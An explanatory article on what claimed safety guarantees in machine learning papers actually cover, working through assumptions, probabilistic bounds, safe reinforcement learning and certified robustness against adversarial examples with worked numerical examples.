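# What claims of guaranteed safety in machine learning papers actually guarantee

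## What a safety guarantee in machine learning is

A safety guarantee in machine learning is a statement, supported by a mathematical proof or statistical derivation, that a system has a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold. A paper's abstract often gives only a short version, such as "our method guarantees safety". This leaves out which system the guarantee covers (a physical machine or a set of equations that describe one), what counts as safe, what state the system must start in, which disturbances it can withstand, and whether "guarantees" means always or nearly always.

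The answers to these questions are usually in the body of the paper. The abstract of *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) describes robot controllers that perform well "while maintaining provable safety". The body gives the conditions. The theorem assumes that the equations of motion are known and deterministic, meaning that chance plays no part in them. It covers a run only if the robot starts in a state from which a backup controller can bring it into a small region within a fixed time, without breaking the safety limits on the way. A simple controller provably keeps the robot inside that region. In one of the simulated experiments, where a drone flies a loop, "safe" means that the drone stays below a ceiling of three metres. A drone that hit a person at a height of two metres would meet that definition. The theorem is real, but none of these conditions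 appear in the abstract.

### Classifiers, policies, specifications and threat models

A classifier takes an input, such as a camera image, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "lamp post". Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. It produces a policy, which is a function that takes the current situation and returns the system's next action. A delivery robot could contain both, with a classifier to find people in the camera image and a policy to steer around them. A guarantee about either one is not a guarantee about the whole robot. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how to get from partial guarantees about a neural network to strong guarantees about the whole autonomous system as unknown, then proposes a method for systems whose other parts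 have design models.

The specification is the formal statement of the property to be proved. For robots, it is usually a region of allowed states chosen by the author, called a "safe set", and safety means never leaving it. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes: Reinforcement Learning without Safety Concerns* (Tsai, Zahed et al., 2026) counts a simulated quadcopter as safe as long as its tracking error, roughly the gap between its actual and planned flight, stays within a limit. This specification does not cover whether the planned path runs into anything.

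A hazard is a way the system can cause harm, whether or not anyone has listed it. A specification covers only the hazards that somebody has identified and expressed in a formula, and some can't be expressed that way. For example, there is no equation for what a pedestrian looks like. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that some learned systems therefore have samples instead of the specification a conventional system would have.

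The threat model is the set of attacks or disturbances that a guarantee considers. For a classifier, it might be every change to an image that shifts no pixel's brightness by more than one per cent. For a robot, it might be gusts up to a certain strength or pedestrians up to a certain speed. For deliberate attacks, the US standards institute NIST has an official taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which classifies attackers by their goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. A guarantee does not cover anything outside its threat model. For example, tape is easy to obtain, but the classifier's guarantee does not cover a strip of it over the camera lens, because that changes brightness by far more than one per cent.

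### Proof and test

A proof covers every case in a stated set, not just the ones the system was tested on.

The sets get large very quickly. A 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 pixels. If each pixel can go up one brightness level, go down one, or stay the same, the image has up to 3<sup>784</sup> variants, or about 10<sup>374</sup>. Testing can cover only a negligible fraction of them. To prove that the classifier gives them all the same label, one has to reason about the whole set, as one does when proving something about all even numbers.

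Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) explain in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that tests and simulations can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. A proof can show this for the model, but it cannot show that the model resembles the world. A tester can also work with a loose requirement ("it shouldn't bump into things") and use judgement about borderline cases, whereas a prover needs a precise logical formula.

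For a physical machine, proof is not simply better than testing. In *VertexCBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) ran a mobile robot through ten trials in which one or two pedestrians deliberately stepped into its path, and it hit nobody. This is weak statistical evidence. If the trials are independent, ten clean runs are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true collision rate as high as 26 per cent. But the trials included the effects of physical wheels, a physical floor and delayed sensor readings. A theorem about a frictionless vehicle covers every case it models but leaves out those effects.

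### From the model to the real system

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) give separate names to the two sides of this divide in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers on software-controlled physical machines.

An abstract guarantee, $\hat{G}$, is a property of a model $m$ together with the materials $x$ that engineers had at design time, such as training data and calibration logs. It is a matter of mathematics or computation, and somebody can establish it without owning a robot. An operational guarantee, $G$, is the claim that a real system $w$ has the property in its real environment $e$, and events can prove it false. An assumption, $A$, connects the two: it is a condition on the combination of all four things that must be true for the guarantee to apply. Written as a formula, the link looks like this:

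$$\hat{G}(m,x) \ \text{ and } \ A(w,e,m,x) \ \Longrightarrow \ G(w,e)$$

The arrow means "implies". If the model has the property, and the assumptions hold for the real system, then the real system has the property.

The makers of a delivery robot would want a theorem that it never hits people. Mitsch and colleagues proved something close to this using a theorem prover, a program for constructing and checking formal proofs. Their property, "passive safety", is that whenever the robot is moving, its distance to every obstacle is greater than zero. A collision can therefore happen only while the robot is standing still.

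In their model the robot drives forward along arcs, accelerates at no more than $A$ (an acceleration here, not the assumption above), brakes at a rate of at least $b$, takes a fresh decision at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds, and starts from rest. Obstacles may move in any direction, maliciously if they like, at any speed up to $V$. A robot at speed $v$ that accelerates until its next decision can reach the speed $s = v + A\varepsilon$. The controller may accelerate only if the gap to the nearest obstacle is larger than

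$$\varepsilon\,\frac{v+s}{2} \; + \; \frac{s^2}{2b} \; + \; V\left(\varepsilon + \frac{s}{b}\right)$$

and otherwise it brakes, or stays put if it has already stopped. The first term is the ground the robot covers before it can decide again, while it may still be speeding up. The second is its braking distance from the speed $s$. The third is the ground an approaching person covers in all that time. Nobody trained anything here, so $x$ is nearly empty, but the result also extends to other control algorithms if a check at run time holds each of their decisions to the same condition. A learned policy could come under the theorem that way.

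A robot might plausibly move at 1.5 m/s, accelerate at 1 m/s², brake at 2 m/s² and make a decision every 0.2 seconds, among people who walk at up to 2 m/s. The required gap is then about 3.1 metres. The theorem holds for these values because it holds for all values of its symbols. This abstract guarantee is as certain as anything in engineering.

The guarantee applies on a real pavement only if its assumptions hold there. A jogger at 5 m/s breaks the assumption about $V$, and the robot would have needed 6.3 metres instead of 3.1. Wet leaves that halve the braking break the assumption about $b$, and the robot would have needed 5.6 metres. If the computer stalls for a full second, it needs 8.1 metres. The controller also needs people's positions. Mitsch and colleagues prove versions of the theorem that tolerate sensor error up to a bound, but these don't cover a person whom the classifier misses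 altogether, because that error is not bounded.

If all the assumptions hold, so does the operational guarantee that this robot, on this pavement, is never moving when it touches someone. That is still somewhat weaker than what most listeners would understand by "must not hit people". Mitsch and colleagues remark that a passively safe robot can "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", for instance right in front of a cyclist who has no room to brake. They define and prove a stronger property to address this, which needs further assumptions about how fast the cyclist reacts and how well the brakes work.

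The arrow in the formula runs only one way. If an assumption fails, the robot may still avoid hitting anyone (the jogger may swerve), but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect that. For the robot in the ten trials, Derajić and colleagues had trained the safety function, a learned formula whose value should stay at or above zero, on an idealised vehicle. The real one had slipping tyres, motors with their own dynamics, and noisy, delayed perception. In a trial they describe in detail, the value dipped slightly below zero as pedestrians passed. Nobody got hurt, because they had trained the function with robot and pedestrian radii a few centimetres larger than the true ones. They also write that their method gives no formal error bounds on the learned function. Neither condition on the left of the arrow was met, so the robot's good behaviour is evidence of good engineering and a sensible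 margin, but not of a guarantee.

An assumption is useful only if someone can find out whether it is true. For example, someone with a speed gun could refute the assumption that "pedestrians here move at no more than 2 m/s". Li and colleagues left statements that can't be checked, such as "the environment behaves reasonably", out of their survey. Their worked example, which matters most for learned components, is the assumption of no distribution shift, meaning that the data behind the guarantee does not differ from the data the system encounters in use. If a robot's makers collected all their data in summer, this assumption fails on the first day of snow, even though the robot's code has not changed.

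A paper can also drop a condition from its assumptions and instead weaken the guarantee each time the condition fails. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) bounds how often a robot in a crowd comes closer to people than a set clearance. The bound rises with every moment at which the tracker has lost a pedestrian or the planner can find no move that passes its safety check. The guarantee therefore remains true for a robot with a bad tracker, but it may be worthless, since a bound of 100 per cent is always true.

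### Four families of guarantee

Most published guarantees belong to one of four families. The families overlap, since a paper on robot learning may take its proof from formal verification and its error rate from statistics, but they address questions different enough that answering one does not answer another.

A **robustness certificate** is a computed proof that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, can alter the label a classifier gives it. The certificate doesn't show that the label is correct. If a classifier mistakes a pedestrian in an image for a lamp post, the image can still have a valid certificate.

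**Safe reinforcement learning** concerns a policy that acts over time, where each action changes the situation for the next. The guarantee is that the system will stay within its safety limits as it acts, and it may or may not cover the period when the system is still learning. Staying within the limits can mean at least two things. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common definition, in which the expected total of some safety cost must not exceed a threshold. Yun and colleagues instead require every state of every run to lie in the safe set. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.01 per run, a policy that hits someone in one run out of a hundred meets the first requirement but violates the second.

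**Statistical guarantees** use a system's results on a sample of cases to bound how often it will go wrong on new ones, with a stated level of confidence. Some concern coverage, the share of cases in which a predicted set (of labels, or of places where a pedestrian might be in two seconds) contains the true answer. Others concern whole runs of a machine. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) offers "rigorous probabilistic safety guarantees" for policies in environments with unknown dynamics, over a finite period and for starting states drawn from an unknown distribution. "Rigorous" here means that an exact proof establishes the probability.

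**Formal verification** checks whether a precise description of a system (a network, a program, or a model like that of the delivery robot) satisfies a specification in every case the specification covers. It produces either a proof or a counterexample that anyone can run. Somebody has to write the specification first, and the proof applies to that specification even if it is the wrong one.

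## How to restate a claimed guarantee with its conditions

Before judging a claimed guarantee, a reader has to write it out in full. This takes seven steps:

1. Find the theorem behind the claim. If there is none, the claim is an experimental result and the other steps do not apply.
2. Write down the property, using the paper's own definition of words like "safe".
3. Say what the property holds over, such as one input, every input in a set, or every run from certain starting states.
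4. Name each source of randomness, and say whether the theorem averages over it or holds for nearly all of its outcomes.
5. Give the time horizon.
6. List every assumption, including those in definitions, algorithm listings and appendices.
7. Mark the assumptions that someone other than the authors could check.

### The steps applied to one paper

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that, according to the abstract, "maintains safety throughout the learning process". The equations of motion of the machine it controls are unknown, so the algorithm draws random guesses at them, called samples, and runs only policies that are safe under every sample.

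The theorem behind the claim uses the common definition of safety, a limit $d$ on the expected total cost of a run. According to an appendix, this does not guarantee a cost of at most $d$ in every run. In a test with a remote-controlled race car, the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with tyres, and the researchers set the limit high enough to allow minor contacts. "Safe" here means that the car doesn't hit the tyres too hard on average.

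The property holds for every policy that the algorithm runs while learning, and for the one it returns at the end. It holds on average over the starting state and the random disturbances within a run. It also holds only with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the data gathered in learning and the random draw of samples, where the user chooses $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to one learning process in ten may break the limit. Each run lasts $T$ steps, after which somebody has to return the machine to the start. The algorithm also keeps a margin below $d$ that grows with $T^2$, so runs twice as long need four times the margin, unless the samples are more accurate.

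The paper states three numbered assumptions. First, the disturbances are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Second, the true equations differ from the engineers' prior model by at most a known bound $B$, using a measure that reflects both how large and how jagged the difference is. Third, at least one policy is safe, with some margin, under all the equations that $B$ allows.

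At least five more conditions appear elsewhere in the paper: costs have a known maximum, the algorithm knows the cost function, somebody can reset the machine, each chosen policy meets the tightened limit under every sample, and there are enough samples. A lemma gives the number of samples needed. For a machine with two state variables, $B = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it is more than 24,000, even leaving out a term that would raise it further. In their main simulations, Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples, to match the computation used by an earlier method, and a penalty that discouraged violations of the limit without ruling them out. For the race car they used five neural networks, and they write that the theorems do not carry over to that version. The experiments are evidence that the method works, but the theorem does not cover them.

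Anyone can count the samples, and anyone with logged data can test whether the disturbances look Gaussian. The bound $B$ is much harder to check. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, studied the same kind of bound in algorithms that tune a controller's settings. They concluded that engineers currently have no way to derive it from what they ordinarily know about a machine, and their experiments showed that a wrong value can lead to significant safety violations. Picking a huge value doesn't work either, because the algorithm can then get stuck with nothing new that it is allowed to try (*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2024). Fiedler and colleagues' algorithm relies instead on a limit to how fast performance can change as the settings change, and a limit on the noise. An engineer can often estimate the first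 of these from physics or a detailed simulation.

Written out, Vignola and colleagues' guarantee is roughly this:

> Suppose the disturbances are independent and Gaussian, the true equations lie within a known distance $B$ of the prior model, and some policy is safe under all the equations this allows. Suppose also that the algorithm draws enough samples and meets its tightened limit under each sample. Then, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the learning process, every policy it runs has an expected total cost of at most $d$ per run of $T$ steps.

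It is still a substantial result, since most learning algorithms promise nothing of the kind about the period when they are still learning.

The sixth step is easy to get wrong, even for specialists. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports on AI agents that translated a textbook into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The agents often missed assumptions that the textbook had introduced far from where it used them, and nobody could prove the resulting theorems. Published papers also omit assumptions. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers restated 50 theorems from a top mathematics journal, then had AI models audit the results. In seven cases, the original paper had omitted an assumption without which the theorem was false, though most of these omissions were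 trivial. In eleven others, the researchers had made a mistake in the restatement, so a second reader should check the restatement too.

### What the word "guarantee" can mean

Authors use "guarantee" for claims of very different strength.

| The property holds | Example | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| For every input | Every run from an allowed starting state stays in the safe set | Nothing unsafe, as long as the assumptions hold |
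| For one input | Small changes to this photograph do not alter its label | The next photograph may have no such protection |
| With high probability | At least 999 runs in 1,000 are free of collisions | The other run may end very badly |
| On average | The expected cost per run is at most 0.1 | A few runs may have an enormous cost |
| In the limit of infinite data | The error rate approaches its target as the data grow | With the data at hand, the error rate may be anything |
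| During training | Every policy tried meets the limit | Learning may stop at a policy that achieves little |
| After training | The final policy meets the limit | The machine may crash many times on the way there |

Some of these combine. Vignola and colleagues' theorem holds on average, with high probability, both during and after training.

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 999 of 1,000 runs and a cost of 100 in the other run. Its average cost is 0.1, so it meets a limit of 0.1 on average cost. A policy with a cost of 0.1 in every run meets the same limit. If 0.1 represents a scuffed wheel and 100 represents a broken leg, few people would call the two policies equally safe.

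A limit on the average cost somewhat limits how often disasters can happen. If costs are never negative and average at most 0.1, a cost of 100 or more can occur in at most one run in 1,000. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the probability that a run is ever unsafe is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps in it, so limiting that number also limits the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses this to build a cost function for which a limit on the average implies a limit on the probability of any violation. The implication is only approximate when, as is common, later costs count for less than earlier ones. Nor does a limit on the probability imply the same limit on the average. A policy that is unsafe for 100 steps in one run out of 1,000, and safe in all the others,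 has a violation probability of only 0.001 but an average of 0.1 unsafe steps per run.

Guarantees that hold only in the limit of infinite data are the easiest to mistake for something stronger. Suppose engineers do 100 test runs of the policy that costs 100 in one run out of 1,000. There is a 90 per cent chance that every test run costs nothing. If so, Student's t-test, a standard way to bound an average, gives an upper bound of zero on the policy's average cost, although the true average is 0.1. For data like these, the test becomes accurate only as the number of runs grows. Hoeffding's inequality is valid for any number of independent runs with costs between 0 and 100. It gives an upper bound of about 12, which is correct but too high for someone who needs to show a bound of 0.1. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposes algorithms of both sorts. It calls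 those that use approximate bounds "quasi-Seldonian" and recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind them.

For reinforcement learning, Wachi and colleagues record whether each algorithm guarantees safety during training, after training, both or neither. They list constrained policy optimisation, one of the best-known methods, as guaranteeing neither. Algorithms that learn only from recorded data are trivially safe during training because they never control the machine.

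### One probability inside another

Many statistical guarantees contain two probabilities. Li and colleagues, whose survey supplied the terms "abstract guarantee" and "operational guarantee", recommend writing them like this:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{the property holds}] \geq 1-\alpha\Big] \geq 1-\delta$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of the data and $\Omega$ covers the chance events during use. This means that, with confidence $1-\delta$ over the data, the property holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$ during use.

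Suppose a delivery robot completes 2,995 independent test runs without a collision. A robot that collides in more than one run in 1,000 would do this less than 5 per cent of the time. The engineers can claim $\alpha = 0.001$ with $\delta = 0.05$, provided that conditions in use match those in the tests.

The two numbers describe different risks. $\alpha$ applies to individual runs, so a fleet that makes 10,000 runs could have about ten collisions. $\delta$ concerns the chance that the engineers were lucky in their tests. In that case, the true collision rate is higher than one in 1,000 for every robot of that design, and nobody finds out until the collisions mount up. Combining the two into "94.9 per cent safe" hides this difference.

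Some guarantees have only one probability because they average over the data as well. One example is the standard guarantee of conformal prediction, a method for building sets that contain the true answer with a chosen probability. Engineers who ask for 90 per cent coverage get it on average over all the calibration sets (the data used to tune the method) that they might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that coverage with the set they actually drew may not be close to 90 per cent, and gives a formula for how much it varies. With 100 calibration cases, true coverage is below 90 per cent about 45 per cent of the time, and below 85 per cent about 6 per cent of the time.

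*TRAQ* (2023), which applies such methods to question answering, calls the nested form the stronger of the two for this reason. Getting it requires aiming for a lower error rate than the one wanted. For example, engineers who have 1,000 calibration cases and want 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most 10 per cent should set the method to aim for about 6 per cent, according to a formula in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022).

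Even the nested form usually averages over inputs. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, a predictor that is always right about adults and always wrong about children has 90 per cent coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives limits on how uneven coverage can be. The simplest such argument shows that if overall coverage is 90 per cent, at most a fifth of inputs can have an error rate of 50 per cent or more.

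### How risk builds up over time

A small risk per step can be a large risk per run. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in 10,000 steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63 per cent. A robot that makes a decision every 0.2 seconds takes 10,000 steps in 33 minutes.

The chance of any violation depends heavily on whether violations at different steps are independent. Suppose that violations come only when the camera fogs up, and that each episode of fog lasts for 100 steps. The same average risk per step then gives roughly a 1 per cent chance of any violation in 10,000 steps. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) criticises per-step guarantees for ignoring how violations at different times are related, and so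 misrepresenting the risk of a whole mission.

Authors who don't know how the steps are related can add up the risks of the individual steps. This always gives a valid upper bound (Boole's inequality), but for long runs the bound is often useless. In the example the sum is 100 per cent, and to promise a 1 per cent risk over 10,000 steps this way, the engineers would need a risk of one in a million per step. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a guarantee about the next few steps to a whole drive by adding up the risks of blocks of steps, and concludes that the total violation probability "grows at most linearly with time". That is correct, but if each block had a 5 per cent risk, the bound would reach 100 per cent after 20 blocks.

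### What 104 papers state about their assumptions

Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on software-controlled physical machines, published between 2014 and 2024, to see which conditions researchers write down. Of these, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, meaning checks and safeguards that work while the machine operates. They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, or about four assumptions and three guarantees per paper. Vignola and colleagues' safety theorem alone needs at least eight assumptions.

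The researchers first read each paper for its guarantees, their conditions, and any remark on what happens if a condition fails. As well as "assume", they looked for "under", "given", "subject to" and "provided that", which are useful search terms for anyone listing a paper's assumptions. Next, they gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags and each guarantee one or more of nine. Finally, they sorted the assumption tags into four groups. Two people coded a sample of 10 to 20 per cent to check consistency.

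Modelling assumptions, such as "these equations describe the vehicle", made up 53.8 per cent of the 637 tags given to assumptions. External constraints (the surroundings, other agents, faults and outside tools) accounted for 19.0 per cent, physical conditions for 18.7 per cent, and sensing and perception for only 8.5 per cent. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees about performance or about whether a workable plan exists. Papers can state sensing assumptions explicitly. For example, Li and colleagues cite a controller by Yang and Ozay whose safety proof requires that at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements go missing, which an engineer can check against a log.

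The papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, although networks are common in these machines. The few they stated mostly described properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how sharply the output can change with the input. Most papers treated a network like any other mathematical function in the model. When a guarantee from one of these papers fails, it is hard to tell whether the network caused the failure.

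Many safety and robustness guarantees also hold only from certain starting states, as do the guarantees for Yun and colleagues' robot controllers. Two methods that both claim robustness may therefore cover different sets of starting states, and a user may assume protection that nobody has proved.

Li and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their survey. Manual coding is subjective, and the broadest tag, for how a paper represents its system, made up 35.5 per cent of the total and may have absorbed assumptions about sensors or networks. They selected papers by keyword and required explicit guarantees, which probably favoured modelling and verification over perception. Some papers may also have left out assumptions to fit a page limit. The broad tag and the selection method would both lower the figure for sensing and perception, so the true share of such assumptions is probably higher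 than 8.5 per cent. But most readers will still miss an assumption about a camera if it appears only as part of a general model of the system.

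## What a robustness certificate rules out

A robustness certificate holds for changes to an input up to a certain size, called its certified radius. Researchers began computing certificates because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Many early defences worked only until somebody designed a stronger attack. A certificate covers every change within its radius, including changes nobody has thought of yet.

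### Interval propagation

One way to compute a certificate is to send a range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose a toy classifier receives two numbers, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.05. The first layer computes $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 + x_2$, and replaces any negative result with zero. The second layer computes the margin $2h_1 - h_2 + 0.5$. The label is "pedestrian" if the margin is positive and "lamp post" otherwise.

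1. The inputs lie in the ranges 0.55 to 0.65 and 0.15 to 0.25.
2. So $h_1$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and $h_2$ between 0.7 and 0.9. Neither can be negative.
3. The margin is therefore at least $2 \times 0.3 - 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.2$, and the label is always "pedestrian".

If the attacker can change each number by 0.1, the same steps give a lower bound of −0.1, so there is no certificate. But the label is still safe, because the true margin never falls below 0.1. The bound is too low because the calculation combined the smallest $h_1$, which requires $x_1 = 0.5$, with the largest $h_2$, which requires $x_1 = 0.7$, and $x_1$ can't be both.

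The method is sound, meaning it never certifies a label that could change (rounding errors in the program aside), but it often fails to certify a label that could not change. Exact verifiers avoid this but need much more computation. According to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), engineers have to train a network specially to keep the ranges narrow, and interval methods take too much time and memory to be feasible for complex networks.

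### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard form of a method that works for networks of any size. It turns an existing "base" classifier into a new "smoothed" one:

1. Add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every value in the image.
2. Run the base classifier on the noisy copy and record the label.
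3. Repeat many times. The smoothed classifier's label is the most common one.

Suppose the base classifier gives the winning label to a share of at least $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and any other label to at most $p_B$. The smoothed classifier's label then stays the same for every change to the image of length less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

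The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values, where each value runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.975) \approx 1.96$. Most researchers estimate only $p_A$ and use $1 - p_A$ for $p_B$, which simplifies the formula to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

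The proof bounds how many votes a small change to the image can swing. Shifting the image shifts its cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and most votes stay the same. In the worst case, the base classifier separates the labels with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, and a shift of length $d$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by $d/\sigma$. The winning label keeps its majority until $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ reaches zero. The theorem holds for any base classifier. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius.

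Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and then, typically, 100,000 more to find a lower bound on $p_A$. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, all 100,000 copies get the guessed label, and the user accepts a failure probability of 0.001. If $p_A$ were below $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$, the chance of this result would be less than 0.001. The lower bound is therefore 0.99993, which corresponds to 3.81 standard deviations, and the certified radius is $0.5 \times 3.81 \approx 1.9$.

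With these settings, no image can get a larger radius, even if the classifier gives every image the same label. A million copies would raise the limit only to about 2.2. If 1,000 of the 100,000 copies get a different label, the radius drops to about 1.1.

The failure probability is the chance that the algorithm issues a false certificate for a given image. Among 50,000 images, 50 certificates could be false on average. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that a lower failure probability would require many more noisy copies. In the example, however, lowering the failure probability to one in a million with the same number of copies reduces the radius only from 1.9 to 1.8.

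Computing time is a more serious problem. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. This gives engineers a reason to certify the smoothed classifier and then deploy the much faster base classifier, which the certificates do not cover.

### How small a certified radius is

Papers on ImageNet often report results for a radius of 0.5. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.5 evenly over them, each value moves by $0.5/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0013$, or about a third of one grey level on the usual 256-level scale. This change is too small to see or to store in an ordinary image file.

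The attacker can also concentrate the change, moving a single value by 127 levels or 100 values by about 13 levels each. But turning a 20-by-20-pixel patch from mid-grey to black is a change of length 17, more than 30 times the radius. Changing every value by one per cent gives a length of 3.9, so a certificate of radius 0.5 does not cover all such changes either.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) is unusually clear about this kind of mismatch. It considers an attacker who can alter each relevant feature of network traffic by up to 0.05, and calculates that the combined change has a maximum length of 0.19 to 0.26, depending on the number of features. It states that its certified radii of 0.05 and 0.15 "do not fully cover" this attacker.

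Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius also means little without some idea of how far apart the inputs are. One dataset might have all its other examples within a distance of 2 from a given input, while another might have none that close.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at a radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and with a certificate of radius at least $r$, so it can't exceed ordinary accuracy. If a classifier labels every image "pedestrian", its certificates on images of lamp posts don't count toward certified accuracy, because those labels are wrong.

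*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reported some of the best recent results for smoothing. Its method uses an image-generating model to remove most of the noise from each copy before passing it to the base classifier, and trains the classifier on examples where the denoising works poorly.

Hu and colleagues instead limit how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. If the winning score leads by 2, and a change of length 1 can reduce the lead by at most 1, the radius is 2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build networks with such a limit. A single run on the input then gives a certificate, with no sampling and no failure probability. However, the limit for a whole network is the product of the limits for its layers, which is often far too pessimistic. Hu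 and colleagues therefore use layers that preserve lengths exactly, and have scaled the design up to two billion parameters.

| Method | Test images | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67 | 49 |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57 | 37 |
| Smoothing with noise removal, 2025 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 79 | 74 |
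| Smoothing with noise removal, 2025 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 79 | 64 |
| Limited rate of change, 2026 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| Limited rate of change, 2026 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Limited rate of change, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| Limited rate of change, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7 | 55.8 |

CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, is much easier than ImageNet. Progress since 2019 is considerable, but the 2025 figures for ImageNet come from only 100 images. With a result of 74 out of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true certified accuracy is about 64 to 82 per cent. Hedayatnia and colleagues report a lead of six images over the best earlier version of their method.

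### What does not follow from a certificate

A certificate does not show that the label is correct, so even a useless classifier can have one for every input. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a random classifier that ignores its input, returns the same label with probability 0.75, and is wrong most of the time.

A certificate also does not show that the input is unaltered. An attacker who changes an image by more than the certified radius can reach a point where the wrong label has a valid certificate, which proves that small changes will not correct the mistake.

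As Cullen and colleagues accept, a certificate still gives some protection if the attacker can make only small changes. Suppose a camera image arrives with a certificate of radius 0.5, and the attacker can make only changes smaller than 0.5. The original image then lies within the radius, so the model gives it the same label, and the attack has not changed the result. This guarantee depends on the assumed limit on the attacker's changes, and the certificate is not evidence for that limit.

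Rotating a picture slightly or shifting it sideways changes many pixel values at once, so a certificate for small changes is unlikely to cover it. Such a certificate is also unlikely to cover a sticker on a road sign. Researchers can compute certificates for other kinds of change, but each kind needs its own proof.

A certificate covers one input and its close neighbours. A certified accuracy of 74 per cent describes a set of test images, and a new image from the robot's camera has a certificate only if the robot computes one. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three things called a "certified defence": training a network to do well under the worst small changes to its inputs, measuring certified accuracy on test data, and checking each input during use, with the system declining to answer if the check fails. Only the third gives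 a guarantee about a new input.

The system also needs something safe to do when it declines to answer. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can make a smoothed classifier decline often, using changes to the input slightly smaller than those that would alter its label. A delivery robot that stops whenever its classifier declines may not hit anyone, but an attacker could strand it in the middle of a road.

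### Whether certificates are worth having

Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". They worry that people who hear the word "guaranteed" will neglect other protections. They also cite their 2024 finding that certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who knows the certified radius can skip all smaller changes, since none of them will succeed. The certificate remains true, but the attacker may need less effort to find a successful change outside it. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A company that runs the classifier on its own servers can easily do this. If the network's weights are public, anyone can compute the certificates, so withholding them achieves little.

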